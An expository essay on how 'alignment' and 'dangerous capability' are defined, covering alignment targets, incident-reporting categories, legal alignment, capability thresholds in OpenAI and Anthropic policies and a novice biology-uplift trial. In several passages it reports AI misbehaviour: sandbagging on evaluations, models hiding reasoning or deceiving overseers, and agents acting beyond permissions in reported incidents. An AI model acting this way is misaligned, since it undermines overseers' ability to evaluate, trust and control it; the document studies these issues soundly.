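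The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several possible alignment targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). An assistant aligned with instructions does what Anna tells it, so it writes the post. If she adds "make sure the whole town sees it", it might message every resident at three in the morning. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that systems should not be this literal. An assistant aligned with her intentions would understand that she wants to attract customers without getting a reputation for harassment, so it would post once, at a sensible hour. But she also intends to damage Bell, and aligning the assistant with her intentions does not protect him.

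A third target is the preferences that people reveal through their behaviour. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) summarizes the problems Gabriel found with this target. People prefer some things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that choices do not show the reasons behind them. For example, the data look the same whether someone puts a career before relationships because of ambition or social pressure.

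The target could instead be Anna's interests, meaning what is good for her regardless of what she says or wants. Applying this target requires knowing what is good for her, a question the welfarist definition of enhancement left open. Economists have tried to avoid this question by correcting mistakes in people's preferences. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, economists then have to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and they cannot work this out from the preferences themselves.

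Values, meaning moral beliefs and principles, are the first of these targets that could protect Bell for his own sake. But people who think a convict deserves a fresh start after prison will want the assistant to refuse, while people who think the public is entitled to the truth will want it to help. The law is another possible target. Changing the facts of the case shows which facts matter under each target.

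| Target | The town would welcome the post | The town would turn against Anna | The law forbids publishing old convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it |
| Intentions | Writes it | Warns her that it will cost her customers | Warns her if she doesn't want legal trouble |
| Anna's interests | Writes it | Advises against it | Advises against it if she is likely to be caught |
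| The value of a fresh start | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The public's right to the truth | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it, unless obeying the law matters more |
| Law | May write it or refuse | May write it or refuse | Refuses |

Two companies could both truthfully call their assistants "aligned" even if one assistant wrote the post and the other refused to.

### The technical question and the normative question

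Gabriel is usually cited for dividing the alignment problem into two parts. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) describes the technical part as how to encode values or objectives in a system, and the normative part as which ones to encode. Guide 51 similarly separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to tolerate it. Two engineers who disagree about what Anna's assistant should do could still agree on whether it follows instructions.

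*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that the normative part of alignment is also political. Instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and researchers have tended to consider one human operator at a time. Bell is not the operator, so such research leaves him out. People need to agree on the principles if nobody is to impose their views on everyone else. Gabriel considered values the best target available, but that does not settle which values to choose or who should choose them.

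Engineers can also answer the normative question without noticing. In a common training method, raters compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. An engineer who picks this method because the comparisons are easy to collect has also chosen preferences as the target and the raters as the people whose preferences count. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, report that most alignment techniques train systems either to comply with policies that companies write or to satisfy individual users. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its Claude models included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service, a combination that no engineering requirement explains.

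### Three things researchers try to align

Jha and colleagues find three broad ideals in the research literature, which differ in what researchers want to align and what they want to align it with. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if its measurable behaviour is what its developers intended. Under "social judiciousness", a product used by real people is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. "Takeover avoidance" concerns the aims of future systems more capable than people. Such a system would be misaligned if it steered the world towards undesirable outcomes, perhaps while hiding its aims until nobody could interfere.

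Anna's assistant could meet the first ideal by writing a clear and accurate post, but fail the second if thousands of people used it to expose their neighbours' old convictions. A researcher concerned with AI takeover would learn little from the post or from a polite refusal, because neither shows what a far more capable system would aim for.

Jha and colleagues mainly argue that progress on one ideal can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements may stop it from repeating misinformation, which is a gain for social judiciousness. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, might be better at deceiving the people who oversee it. Similarly, training a model so that its written reasoning never offends users may teach it to hide what it is about to do. In both cases, one researcher could report an improvement in alignment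 and another a decline, without either making a mistake.

They anticipate the objection that such conflicts are rare, and concede that some work serves more than one ideal. For example, filtering training data may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of task reliability. But they say they have found no published argument that the ideals broadly support one another. This reply puts the burden of proof on their critics, although their own examples show only that conflicts can occur. They leave for future research how often reducing false statements also makes models better at deception.

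They also argue that no single ideal could unite the three, because the same measure can help one and damage another. That doesn't follow, because a single ideal can have conflicting parts. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure but harm her kidneys, and doctors still regard both blood pressure and kidney function as part of her health. The practical problem for someone writing a rule is that a single ideal of alignment would not tell a developer which part to favour when they conflict.

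The dispute is partly about facts. Jha and colleagues reason that since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. That is probably true of many, but a researcher could also take the danger seriously and still work on biased software because she expects to achieve more there.

Alignment may also need to be judged for something larger than one system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Groups of these models working as an organization achieved business goals more effectively than single models did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. This suggests that a certificate for one model would be weak evidence about a team of them, though the experiment does not show that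 the single models were fully aligned. Edelman and colleagues extend the point to companies. A recommendation system may match its owner's aim of keeping people on a platform, but those people wanted meaningful connection. The platform records that wish as "daily active users", and it reaches the market as quarterly revenue.

### How often researchers state a target

These differences would cause little confusion if every paper stated its target. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined whether researchers in language technology do so. They searched 37,260 abstracts of papers published from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found 1,089 that contained at least two of their keywords, which included "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". They used software to group these papers by topic and removed the groups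 clearly about something else, which left 790. Three annotators read every remaining title and abstract, and judged that 497 papers were about alignment and that 281 of those dealt with text and concerned the social desirability of a system's behaviour.

In this review, a "target" is the intended behaviour of a system, such as avoiding toxic language, and a "normative concept" is the standard behind it, such as a moral principle. The annotators described each paper's target in their own words, and the researchers merged labels that overlapped. When an abstract did not clearly state a target, the annotators wrote "underspecified", which was the most common label.

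Dönmez and Falenska also grouped the 281 papers by vocabulary. The largest group, with 75 papers, treated alignment as learning from people's preferences. Another 45 papers dealt with bias, 32 with safety, and 66 with values, morality or culture. They read the last group closely and found that some papers used established theories or questionnaires from the social sciences, while others applied the word "values" to whatever they could measure or optimize. Papers often left unclear whose judgements counted. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers who rely only on general preferences not claim to align systems with "human values".

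The review covers only English-language papers from one research community. Its labels are based on titles and abstracts, so a paper marked "underspecified" may name its target in the main text. But officials and journalists may read only the abstract, so omitting the target there matters even if the full paper is clear.

### Fixing the target before the outcome

Großmann goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined. One reason is that people use "misaligned" both for departing from a target and for causing harm. Suppose Anna's post leads a stranger to burn down Bell's bakery, and Anna says she never intended this. If observers reconstruct her intention only after the fire, they can call the assistant misaligned, as they could after almost any disaster. Misalignment would then be an untestable explanation for every failure.

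Großmann therefore wants people to set the target beforehand. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. In his example, an AI system in 2000 invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later did severe harm, a test based on outcomes would reclassify the system from aligned to misaligned long after it had acted.

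This is a strong argument against inferring misalignment from harm alone, but outcomes can still be evidence. A bridge collapse doesn't prove that the engineer ignored the specification, but it is a good reason to check. It is also possible to set a target without foreseeing every case. Courts, for example, apply a general standard of reasonable care to accidents that no legislator imagined.

His other reason is that human values differ between people and change over time, and that AI may itself change them. If people got used to assistants that expose old convictions, they might come to approve of the practice, and the assistants would then match values they had helped to produce. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". In reply, Gabriel and Keeling accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible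 than assuming one correct set of values, but says it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That may still help, because people who will never agree about Bell may agree to accept the result of a vote.

A target can also be well defined even if people dispute it and it changes over time. The height cut-off for growth hormone rises as populations grow taller, but a doctor can still determine whether a boy was below it on a given day. Similarly, anyone could test the claim that an assistant follows the March edition of its developer's guidelines, even if the developer rewrites them in April. Großmann's argument works against "aligned with human values", which specifies no single target, but not against "aligned" in general.

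### The approval that comes with the word

On this view, the word is harmless as long as speakers say what a system is aligned with, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give reasons to doubt that they will in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. They write that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and human values in public debate, but usually refers to a narrow proxy in technical work, such as a statistical model of which answers people prefer. They coin "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined term in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while keeping the option of falling back on the technical one. For example, a company could announce its "most aligned model yet", let customers imagine a system of good character, and tell a critic that it only meant a higher score on a test of following instructions.

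Glosslighting is close to Stevenson's persuasive definitions, except that it works best if the public keeps the word's old meaning. Stevenson's speaker, who praised his friend's "deeper culture", wanted the listener to adopt the new one. Glosslighting would fail Aberdein's test of openness, because customers cannot see which meaning the company relies on. LaCroix and colleagues think the effect can also arise without deceit, when different audiences hear the same ambiguous word and institutions reward excitement.

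They add that when a program written in explicit logical rules did something unintended, developers would have called it a bug, whereas people now speak of misalignment. A bug is a defect for the maker to repair, while "misalignment" makes the same failure sound like a philosophical mismatch between people and machines. But "bug" is also inadequate when an assistant ruins Bell exactly as its developer planned, because the assistant works as intended and the objection is to the plan.

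Their evidence on "alignment" is thinner than on some other words. For "hallucination" and "agent" they quote headlines that use the everyday meaning, but for "alignment" they mostly rely on other scholars, and they do not test what readers take the word to mean. It is therefore plausible but unproven that narrow techniques gain approval because the word suggests a richer idea. The best reply is that a complete phrase misleads nobody. If a system is described as "aligned with the user's instructions", Bell can see exactly what he has to fear. But Dönmez and Falenska's results suggest that even specialists often omit the second half of the phrase when they summarize their work, and a press release has less room for it than an abstract.

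### Alignment in European rules and incident reports

The EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" in a recital, one of the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. The phrase does not specify whose intent counts. Anna and Bell are both human, but Anna intends to publish the post and Bell would intend to stop her. Jha and colleagues object that the Act's discussion of auditing does not distinguish between their three ideals, although an audit for demographic bias needs very different methods from an audit of whether a model can copy itself. An official who ordered an "alignment audit" might get a competent audit of a different danger from the one they had in mind.

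The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, meant to help companies meet their duties under the Act, is more precise. It lists misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, and lawlessness as separate tendencies that can make a model risky. A company that uses the list has to consider all three, though it must still work out what "human values" covers.

In 2026 "misalignment" also became a category for reporting incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in early September that it had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. The company promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and published it on September 16. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had used the term "misalignment incident" for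 an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann reports that both documents count unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm.

"Unauthorized" is close to a descriptive criterion, because investigators who disagree about whether an action was bad can still compare it with the agent's permissions. "Otherwise unintended" is vaguer and allows people to reconstruct what was intended after the fact, which Großmann warns against. The Hugging Face case largely avoids this problem because one agent, in a message written during the attack, described it as outside the intended scope.

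This definition leaves the value choices to whoever grants the permissions, usually the developer or its customer. If they allow an agent to publish Bell's conviction, publishing it is not misalignment in this sense, however much harm it does. That may be acceptable in a reporting rule meant to reveal when developers lose control of their systems. An unnecessary report is a small burden, so the category can be broad and defined without reference to harm. But the definition would be a poor test of whether a product is good for the public.

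OpenAI also uses the word with other standards in mind. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the company looks for past conversations in which users' mood worsened, and has AI models judge whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused it. By that standard, a reply could be misaligned because of its effect on the user, even if it exceeded no permission. *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's guidance for software developers, warns that a flag means only that an agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the agent acted contrary to instructions. A published number of "misalignment" cases could therefore refer to unauthorized actions, conversations that went badly for users, or unreviewed flags.

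### Law as the alignment target

Kolt and colleagues survey research on "legal alignment", the design of AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. This differs from regulating the companies that build the systems. Some of the research applies methods of legal interpretation to a company's own guidelines, or uses legal relationships, such as that between employer and employee, as a model for how an assistant should treat its user. The most direct approach is for a system to follow the content of the law as if the rules for humans applied to it. An assistant that wrote advertisements would then avoid fraud even if no fraud law covered software. Laws in California and New York similarly refer to conduct by advanced models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

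The main argument for aligning AI with law is legitimacy. In a democracy, legislatures make law through public procedures and courts give reasons for their decisions, whereas companies write their models' guidelines with little public scrutiny. Another advantage, as Kolt and colleagues note, is that people may disagree about whether an action is moral, but there is often a formal process for determining whether it is lawful. Anna and Bell may never agree about whether the post is fair, but both can read a court's ruling on it. Courts have also clarified vague terms over many cases, while a developer may explain a principle like "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios.

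But someone still has to choose the law. Kolt and colleagues list the decisions designers would face, including which country's law applies, which areas of law to cover, how to interpret the rules and how certain compliance has to be. The relevant country could be where the developer, the user, the servers or the people affected are located. If Bell lived across a border, in a country that protects old convictions, the choice between Anna's law and his would decide the case. The method of interpretation could matter just as much, since an action may comply with a rule's wording but violate its purpose. Many offences also depend on intent, a concept that may not suit software. If companies make these choices, the target is less independent of them than the argument from legitimacy suggests.

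That argument is also weak where the government is not democratic. A developer who promised only to follow local law would have to build a system that helps enforce censorship wherever the law demands it. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to democratic societies under the rule of law, so their argument does not cover other societies.

Another difficulty is that existing laws often rely on the limits of human effort. Großmann cites work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues on public bodies that accept comments and applications. Anyone could send hundreds, but few people had the time, and AI now makes it easy enough to overwhelm the officials who read them. In Anna's country, one baker who exposes a rival's conviction does limited damage, but an assistant that did the same for every customer could make it hard for anyone with a conviction to run a shop, even though each post would be lawful.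 Edelman and colleagues foresee a related problem with trading software that obeys the letter of financial regulations but violates the spirit of market rules. Legislatures can close such gaps, but they usually do so only after someone has exploited them.

Kolt and colleagues would accept much of this, because they describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that complements other approaches. This minimum is appealing in a country with decent laws, where few people would want an assistant that commits fraud, even if it served its user well. But a minimum only rules things out, and the law in Anna's country allows the assistant to write the post and its developer to make it refuse. The people who write the developer's guidelines therefore decide what happens to Bell.

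## Dangerous capabilities and who decides when one is reached

Researchers test what an AI model can do separately from what it tends to do, because knowing what a system is aligned with does not reveal what it could do if a thief copied it or a customer persuaded it to ignore its guidelines. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to propose that developers run "dangerous capability evaluations" during training and before release, and report the results to outsiders. The paper had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, and the term "dangerous capability" entered AI policy largely through it.

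Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities. Some, such as attacking computer systems or acquiring weapons, sound dangerous to almost anyone. Others, such as long-term planning and political strategy, are skills that employers value, and the paper's example of political strategy is a high score in forecasting competitions about world affairs. An attacker would also need many generally useful abilities that the list leaves out, such as understanding text, so Shevlane and colleagues had to judge which contributions to harm were worth singling out.

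They also offer a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. "Extreme" could mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social or political disruption. The assumption makes the rule easier to apply, because an evaluator does not have to guess how many people would want to misuse the model. But it also means that "dangerous" no longer depends on how likely the harm is. Under a similar rule, a large enough chlorine tank beside a town would be highly dangerous even if a leak were very unlikely.

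### What it takes to say that a model can do something

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can find errors in company accounts. This ability would help auditors, but also fraudsters who want to know which false entries an auditor would catch. An examiner gives the model fifty sets of accounts, each with one known error, and it finds ten of the errors. It is not obvious whether the regulator should conclude that the model has the ability.

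*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, proposes that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents with aims of their own. To apply the analysis, an evaluator has to choose test cases and decide what counts as success. For example, the evaluator must decide whether a model has to find the faulty entry in a set of accounts or only tell that something is wrong, since it may be able to do the second but not the first. The test should also resemble the setting in which people will use the model, because a model that does well on textbook accounts may fail with a real firm's.

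The condition "if it tried" matters because a model can fail a test without lacking the ability. For example, developers train models to refuse some requests, and a refusal is poor evidence that the model could not have complied. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) compares the problem with research on infants and animals, whose limited memory or motor control can hide what they know. Language models seem to know more grammar when researchers measure the probabilities they assign to sentences than when researchers ask them whether a sentence is grammatical. A model may also score well without having the ability, by using a shortcut. If most of the errors in the fifty accounts were in the largest figures, a model could do well by always picking the largest figure.

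The answer also depends on where the model ends and its surroundings begin. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core, which takes in a string of text fragments and gives a score to each possible next one. They treat everything else, including prompts, filters and connected software, as background conditions, and regard this boundary as largely a convention. A developer who tests the bare model on the accounts and a regulator who gives it a spreadsheet program could then reach different answers without either making a mistake. Companies sometimes test under conditions that are too unfavourable to the model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, according to the change log of its safety policy (Anthropic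 2026). It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model finds a particular error in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it finds the error at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates reliable capability from lucky guesses by requiring a minimum success rate within a limited amount of computing, but somebody has to choose that rate. An auditor who spends an hour checking each suggestion needs a model that is usually right, while someone who can check each answer in a second, for free, may need only one right answer. The success rate at which a model counts as capable therefore depends partly on how many failures its user can tolerate.

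A model may also recognize a test and hold back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which abilities need special safeguards, calls this "sandbagging". It tells evaluators to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. A model that holds back has not tried, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and its evaluators may not notice.

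"Capability" can still be a descriptive criterion, but a claim such as "the model can find errors in accounts" can be checked only if evaluators state the prompts, tools, number of attempts and conditions for success.

### Compared with what, for whom and against which defences

To call a capability dangerous, an evaluator needs to compare the world with the model to the world without it. A chatbot that repeats what any public library contains adds little danger, even if the subject is alarming. But the result depends on which baseline the evaluator uses. Suppose a company releases four models, and each raises a criminal's chance of success by 20 per cent compared with the previous one. No model looks very dangerous compared with its predecessor, but by the fourth, the chance is more than double what it was before the first release (1.2⁴ is about 2.07).

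In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and if so, whose. They worry that if companies also count the systems they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They also want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks.

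How dangerous a model is also depends on who uses it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it, and either ability can exist without the other. A model's list of suspicious accounting entries might let an accountant uncover a fraud but be of no use to a shopkeeper.

Finally, Koessler and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, because the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how able they are and how well society has prepared. The developer's own safeguards also affect the risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes numerical limits for company thresholds and applies them to the risk before any safeguards are in place. A model could therefore exceed such a limit and still pose little risk to the public once its developer has restricted it. Readers of a headline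 that just called the model "dangerous" would not know whether this referred to the risk before or after safeguards.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator start with the value judgement by setting a risk threshold, which is how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is unacceptable. Analysts would then build a risk model of the ways an AI system could lead to that harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it because capabilities are easier to measure than risks.

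Suppose a government decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 1,000,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that 10 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of succeeding without it. If the model multiplies each person's chance by *m*, the added yearly risk is approximately

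10 × (*m* − 1) / 10,000,000 = (*m* − 1) / 1,000,000.

This reaches the government's limit when *m* is 2, so the capability threshold is the point where a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. No company can test that on real attackers, so it would have to measure how much the model helps volunteers with harmless tasks of similar difficulty and assume that the result holds for real attacks. The threshold changes a great deal when any of the starting figures changes.

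| Change to the example | Largest increase in an attacker's chance that the rule allows |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times |
| The government's limit is ten times stricter | 1.1 times |
| 50 people a year would try to use the model, not 10 | 1.2 times |
| Safeguards stop nine in ten of them | 11 times |

Only the stricter limit reflects a change in values. The other two changes concern attackers and safeguards, and they move the threshold even though the model stays the same. If the rule states each figure separately, a critic who thinks 1 in 1,000,000 is too lax can argue with the government, and one who thinks there are 50 attackers can argue with the analysts.

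Other industries offer little help in choosing the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. By the arithmetic above, a limit at the strict end of that range would forbid a model that raised an attacker's chance by more than a thousandth of one per cent. The scope of the limit also matters, because a limit on harm within twelve months would not cover a weapon that took three years to build.

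The main objection to the proposal is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents, companies know more than governments about their models, and governments know more than companies about terrorists. In the example, the estimated number of attackers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A company that must meet a numerical limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues accept all this and conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.

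The result is still partly a guess, however careful the arithmetic, but a company that forbids only "significant" help has also guessed how much help is too much, without showing anyone its guess. Koessler and colleagues also noticed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and to neglect how likely this was, much as the rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues does. They think this can make thresholds stricter than necessary. They add that if the limit is set before anyone estimates the risk, a company cannot decide afterwards that an inconvenient estimate was acceptable all along.

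### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

Anthropic says its policy was originally based on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI's framework is similar and has two levels. A "High" capability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create threats with no ready precedent. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that killed 5,000 people would count for OpenAI but might fall short of the "extreme" harm that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

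OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring harm to be measurable is sensible for a testing programme, but it can keep an ability off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could still correct. Persuasion is on Shevlane and colleagues' list, but OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025 and now addresses it through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning.

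The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 version of its framework. The wording of CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons, comes from *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes how Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026.

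| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model must be able to do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
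| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | People developing novel weapons | Take the place of world-leading specialists from start to finish | The specialists' expertise |

OpenAI defines its baseline more precisely than Anthropic does. The baseline is a fixed year, so the company has to compare each new model with a world that had no such models, which prevents the problem of the four successive models. Its definition of "novice" is rather far from the ordinary meaning, since a chemistry graduate could qualify. But neither company specifies how much help a model must give to reach the threshold. Two scientists could agree that a model saves a chemistry graduate three weeks of work and still disagree about whether this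 is "meaningful" or "significant".

A threshold with numbers in it can still be ambiguous. Anthropic defined one level of AI research ability as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. In April 2026 it explained that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of its researchers, and that it had intended the first. Researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast, for example if they had to wait for computing power.

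The companies also choose who applies these words. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not describe the capability tests in detail. Anthropic opened its process a little in April 2026, when it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Koessler and colleagues think regulators would have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West would expect the same from the history of safety engineering.

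### What "cannot rule out" does

OpenAI's framework sets the Critical level for cybersecurity at a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or that can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. It is fairly easy to check whether a human intervened, but not whether a model meets the conditions "many", "hardened", "critical" and "novel", unless the company lists the systems and says how well defended they have to be.

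On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By August 18, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

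Whether a company "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold depends on its tests as well as on the model. A company that has run no tests cannot rule out anything, so the phrase might mean that the model is very capable or that the tests are poor. In this case, OpenAI reported strong results in preliminary tests and cited expert assessments, so its statement reflected more than a lack of testing. A claim that there is "no evidence" that a model has reached a threshold also depends on the quality of the tests, and it makes a company that tests badly look good.

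The phrase also affected how OpenAI responded. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, while still in doubt, the company announced stricter controls and monitoring for Astra and paused only the internal work that did not yet meet them. This may have been milder than what the framework required, depending on whether the new controls met the Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. The announcement was still useful to outsiders, who learned of the doubt more than three weeks before the company resolved it.

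A company can also adopt safeguards as a precaution, without deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic did this in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections while unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed a release under ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In case of doubt, the stricter safeguards applied. Deciding what counted as "sufficiently" far still took judgement, but the company had to show that a model was below the threshold before releasing it under ordinary safeguards.

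When a company adds safeguards as a precaution, without finding that its model has reached a threshold, the public is protected early but does not learn whether the company thinks the model is dangerous. Such cases also cannot be counted later as threshold crossings. The same thing happened in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *gentic.news*, Anthropic judged that the threshold for known weapons had been met but the one for novel weapons had not, and introduced protective measures in response to both judgments.

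The wording of CB-2 had changed shortly before. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies, describes the old version as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. A model that let a team of experts work twice as fast might meet the old description but not the new one. In its system card for the two models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which seems closer to the old wording. The model still might not have met the threshold as it stood in April, because that version also concerned novel weapons and the card's remark may not. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and could support this by applying both versions to the same test results and showing that they classify every model the same way.

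*gentic.news* argues that because dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, companies lean towards concluding that a model has "not crossed" a threshold, and it proposes intermediate warning levels. The argument is plausible, especially for novel weapons. No responsible company will let a model build one to see whether it can, so proof that a model has crossed the threshold is unlikely. A company that waits for proof will keep reporting that its models are below the threshold.

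Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026 with its threshold for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

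### One trial and several verdicts

The High and CB-1 thresholds both depend on how much a model helps people who are not experts, and one large public experiment has tested this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together modelled much of the work of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, and 76 had the internet with all such models blocked. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers), so the trial measured how much they helped before safeguards.

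The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with language models either greatly hindering or greatly helping people. If two more people with language models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate.

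So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of any benefit. People with language models also did better in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

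Regulators who accept every one of these numbers could still reach opposite conclusions, depending on who has to prove what.

| Rule | Relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the models only if the main outcome shows a statistically significant benefit | 5.2 per cent against 6.6 per cent | No restriction |
| Restrict them if a benefit of any size is more likely than not | 85.5 per cent probability | Restrict |
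| Leave them unrestricted only if the interval excludes a doubling of success | Interval up to 2.62 | Restrict |
| Leave them unrestricted only if the interval excludes a tripling | Interval up to 2.62 | No restriction |

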